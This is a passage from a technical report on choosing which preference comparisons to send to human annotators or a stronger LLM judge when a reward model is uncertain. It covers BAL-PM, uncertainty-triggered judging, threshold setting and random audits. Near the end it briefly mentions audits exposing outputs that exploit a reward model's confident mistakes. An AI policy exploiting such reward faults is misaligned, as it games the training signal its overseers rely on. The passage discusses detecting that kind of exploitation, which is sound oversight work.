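Every setting beat random choice, which is encouraging. But the random baseline got worse with two and a half times as many labels, so noise must be large compared with many of these differences. The results also don't show which kind of comparison is best. At 1,400 labels, choosing the second response only for its uncertainty gave 59.6%, and choosing it only for its strength gave 59.3%.

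### Asking the same question again

If a reward model's uncertainty is high for one comparison, it is probably high for similar ones too. A rule that ranks each comparison in a large pool separately will therefore send them all for human labeling. Using one query per prompt avoids this problem.

Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, studied this with the human comparisons of Reddit summaries that Gleave and Irving had used without saving any labels. The pool has about 93,000 comparisons but only about 14,000 different prompts. Their reward model had an ensemble of small heads on a frozen 7-billion-parameter language model. They first tried a standard rule called BALD, which picks the comparisons with the largest value of

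U = H(p̄) − (1/K) Σₖ H(pₖ)

where pₖ is head k's preference probability, p̄ is the average and H is the entropy. Like the variance of the heads' probabilities, U is zero when all of them say 0.5, so in principle the rule ignores contested pairs.

BALD was no better than random choice on Reddit summaries. In a typical batch, about 30% of the labels went to a prompt already in the batch. Larger language models with 70 and 140 billion parameters didn't help.

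Melo and colleagues then added a term that favours unusual prompts. Their method, BAL-PM, builds a batch as follows:

1. Compute an embedding of each prompt and its distance to its k-th nearest neighbour among all the prompts. Let D(x) be twice that distance.
2. Count the labelled prompts that are closer than this neighbour, and call the number n(x).
3. Pick the comparison with the highest value of U + β[log D(x) − ψ(n(x) + 1)/d], where d is the dimension of the embedding, β is a weight and ψ is the digamma function, which grows roughly like a logarithm.
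4. Add the comparison to the batch, update the counts, and repeat from step 3 until the batch is full.

The extra term is large for prompts with few labelled neighbours and shrinks as more neighbours are labelled. The heads don't need retraining within a batch because only the counts change.

BAL-PM needed 33% fewer labels than random selection to reach the same log-likelihood on new Reddit comparisons, and 68% fewer on comparisons of news summaries. The reduction on Reddit was almost the same with the larger language models. This is the best evidence with human labels that selecting comparisons non-randomly can reduce the number of labels needed, though people had given all the labels years earlier and the experiment only revealed them on request.

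Part of the saving comes from the pool, which has between six and seven comparisons for each prompt. A pool with one comparison per prompt would contain fewer obvious duplicates, and a limit of one query per prompt would remove such duplicates anyway. Melo and colleagues warn that the method would rate meaningless prompts as valuable if they were scattered widely through the embedding space.

### Calling a stronger judge

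The clearest test of whether to ask comes from Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*. Their trigger calls a language model, DeepSeek-R1, rather than a person. The reward model has 8 billion parameters, learned from 6,766 human comparisons, and reads both responses at once, so arbitrary constants can't affect its estimate. The uncertainty is

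u = √(1 + λφᵀΣφ)

where φ is a vector of random features computed from the embedding of the pair, Σ is a covariance matrix with the same curvature weights as a Laplace approximation, and λ sets the scale. If u exceeds a threshold, the judge's verdict replaces the reward model's. As a control, the researchers sent the same number of randomly chosen pairs to the judge.

| Benchmark | Pairs sent to the judge | Accuracy, random pairs | Accuracy, uncertain pairs |
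|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 24% | 88.2% | 90.6% |
| RewardBench | 43% | 89.1% | 91.6% |
| RM-Bench | 27% | 73.5% | 76.6% |
| RM-Bench | 44% | 77.1% | 81.9% |

Without the judge, accuracy was 87.3% on RewardBench and 68.0% on RM-Bench. Calling the judge on every pair raised it to 92.3% and 88.1%. On RewardBench, a quarter of those calls gave about two thirds of the improvement. On RM-Bench, a similar share gave less than half, partly because the reward model was wrong so often that any pair was worth checking.

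The benefit for a trained policy is less certain. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult requests, the win rate was 28.1% without the judge, 29.8% when the judge decided the most uncertain 18% of pairs, and 28.5% when it decided a similar number of random pairs. But sending a random 6% of pairs to the judge gave 26.5%, which is lower than without the judge, so gaps of one or two points could be noise.

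Xu and colleagues used the verdicts only as rewards for the current policy update and did not retrain the reward model on them. They mention both retraining and sending the most uncertain pairs to human annotators as possible extensions.

### Does anyone ask people this way?

No public account seems to describe a language-model pipeline that requests human labels when the reward model's uncertainty is high, though a developer may have built one without publishing it. The original RLHF method did use ensemble disagreement to choose which comparisons people would label, but for simulated robots and games.

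Developers collect human labels in rounds while a policy improves. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) names Claude and the Llama series as systems trained this way. It describes the standard procedure as passive, because variety in the responses comes only from the policy's randomness.

The closest public example is *OPV* (2025), which trains a model to find errors in long chains of reasoning. The system runs the model several times on each solution and measures the share of runs that give the most common verdict. If this share falls below an adjustable threshold, human experts mark the first error and explain it, and their answers become training data for the next round. Reward models lack this full loop of estimating uncertainty, asking for labels and retraining, but the experts in *OPV* look for objective errors and don't state preferences. *When Self-Belief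 Misleads* (2026) uses selective labelling in reinforcement learning, also for tasks whose answers can be verified.

### Simulated annotators and people

The next table shows how far each preference experiment is from a live request to a person.

| Study | Who answered | What the rule chose |
|---|---|---|
| Dwaracherla and colleagues | Reward model built on Gemini Pro | 2 of 100 responses, for every prompt |
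| Asghari and colleagues | Reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2 of 16 responses, for every prompt |
| Melikidze and colleagues | Language model as judge | 2 of 30 responses, for every prompt |
| Cercola and colleagues | PairRM | 2 of the policy's responses, for every prompt |
| Melo and colleagues | People, before the experiment | Comparisons from a fixed pool |
| Xu and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1 | Whether to ask about a pair |

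Simulated annotators make large experiments possible, but three differences from people could change the results.

The Gemini-based annotators that supplied the labels also judged the final policies or selected responses. A rule for choosing what to label will therefore score better if it helps the reward model learn the annotators' preferences faster, even if some of those preferences are mistakes that people don't share. Having people compare a sample of the final responses would test this cheaply.

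Second, a simulator returns labels immediately. Asghari and colleagues update their models after every 64 labels, so 20,000 labels take 313 updates. If human labels came back overnight, the 313 updates would take most of a year. A practical system would need larger batches, which make duplicates more likely and leave the uncertainty estimates out of date for longer.

Third, uncertain comparisons may take people longer. Xu and colleagues found that sending uncertain pairs to the judge added 3% to 70% more running time than sending the same number of random pairs, depending on the benchmark and threshold. In the invented case, where the estimator raises the error rate among the selected pairs from 20% to 35%, its advantage disappears if uncertain comparisons take annotators 75% longer and the developer pays by the hour. Studies that only count labels don't measure this extra time, so a pilot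 with people should record the time per label.

### Labels spent on contested pairs

A high error rate among flagged outputs doesn't prove that the labels are useful. In the invented example, suppose annotators are evenly split on 1,000 of the 10,000 outputs. They will reject the reward model's choice in about 500 of these whatever it predicts, so more data could correct only about 1,500 of the 2,000 errors.

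A random sample of 1,000 outputs contains 150 correctable errors. Suppose the estimator's most uncertain tenth includes 400 contested outputs, which produce about 200 apparent errors, and 600 other outputs, which contain 150 correctable errors. The estimator then finds about 350 errors in total, as before, but no more correctable errors than the random sample.

To check for this, the developer can buy a second label for 100 flagged outputs and 100 random ones. If annotators always agree on the uncontested outputs, they will disagree on about 20 of the flagged ones and 5 of the random ones. Real data has much more background disagreement, since Melo and colleagues put typical agreement between annotators at 60% to 75%. The developer can still compare the two groups, but may need more than 100 outputs in each.

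If annotators disagree much more on flagged outputs than on others, the estimator is probably picking up label noise. The developer could switch to an estimate based on variance across heads, or write clearer instructions if annotators disagree about what the task requires.

### Setting the trigger

A sensible threshold depends on what an error costs. If a label costs c, finding an error is worth V, and a fraction q(u) of outputs with uncertainty u are errors, it pays to ask when

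q(u) · V > c

If a label costs $2.50 and finding an error is worth $10, the developer should ask for labels at uncertainty levels where more than 25% of outputs are errors. A few hundred labels spread over the whole range of uncertainty are enough for a rough estimate of q(u), the error rate at uncertainty u. When the labels are used for training, V, the value of finding an error, should count only correctable errors, and it will fall as the developer collects more examples of the same mistake.

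The threshold needs resetting after every retraining, because the scale of the uncertainty changes. Suppose the uncertainties are log-normally distributed, with two thirds within a factor of 1.65 of the median, and a threshold flags 1,000 of 10,000 outputs. If retraining halves every uncertainty, the same threshold flags only about 40. This is fine if errors have become equally rare, which a fall in the ensemble's spread doesn't guarantee.

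A change of data can have the same effect. With a threshold of 1.35, Xu and colleagues sent 24% of RewardBench pairs to the judge but only 6.6% of the pairs in policy training. A developer who had used the benchmark to plan a labelling budget would have received about a quarter of the expected requests. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a survey of uncertainty as a control signal, calls threshold rules for tool use "simple but brittle", and the same seems true of threshold rules for requesting labels.

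Sending the most uncertain tenth of every batch keeps the number of requests constant, even when the policy starts to produce strange outputs. A better method is to keep a fixed reference set of outputs, score it again after each retraining, and set the threshold at the value that only 10% of the set exceeds. The rate on familiar data then stays at 10%, while a batch of unfamiliar outputs can trigger more requests. A daily limit on labels can protect the budget, as long as the developer records how many requests the limit blocked.

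### Errors the estimator never flags

No threshold or batch rule will find an error that all the heads make confidently. In the invented case, most of the 1,650 remaining errors could be of this kind. Labelling the most uncertain outputs every week would never reveal them, yet the estimator would appear to work because a good share of its queries would turn up mistakes.

The developer can remedy this by choosing some of the outputs to label at random. Suppose the developer uses 800 labels on the most uncertain outputs and 200 on a random audit of the other 9,200. If 35% of the first group are errors, the developer finds 280 there and about 37 more in the audit. The total is about 317, which is 33 fewer than the 350 the developer would have found by using all 1,000 labels on the most uncertain outputs.

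The random labels let the developer estimate the error rate among outputs with low estimated uncertainty. With 37 errors in 200 labels, the estimate is 18.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 14% to 24%. The estimated total for the whole set is the 280 errors found among the 800 chosen outputs plus 18.5% of the other 9,200, or about 1,980 errors. The chosen labels alone would give an error rate of 35%, which is far too high. Calibration checks should also use the random labels, or weight the chosen ones to correct for how the rule selected them.

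If the error rate in the audit rises close to the rate among flagged outputs, the estimator is no longer useful, because labeling random outputs would find about as many errors. The audit can also expose a new exploit. If 500 of the 9,200 unflagged outputs share a fault that the reward model confidently rewards, 200 random labels will include about 11 of them. If only 50 share it, the audit has about a one-in-three chance of missing them all. Repeating the audit each week makes a miss less likely.
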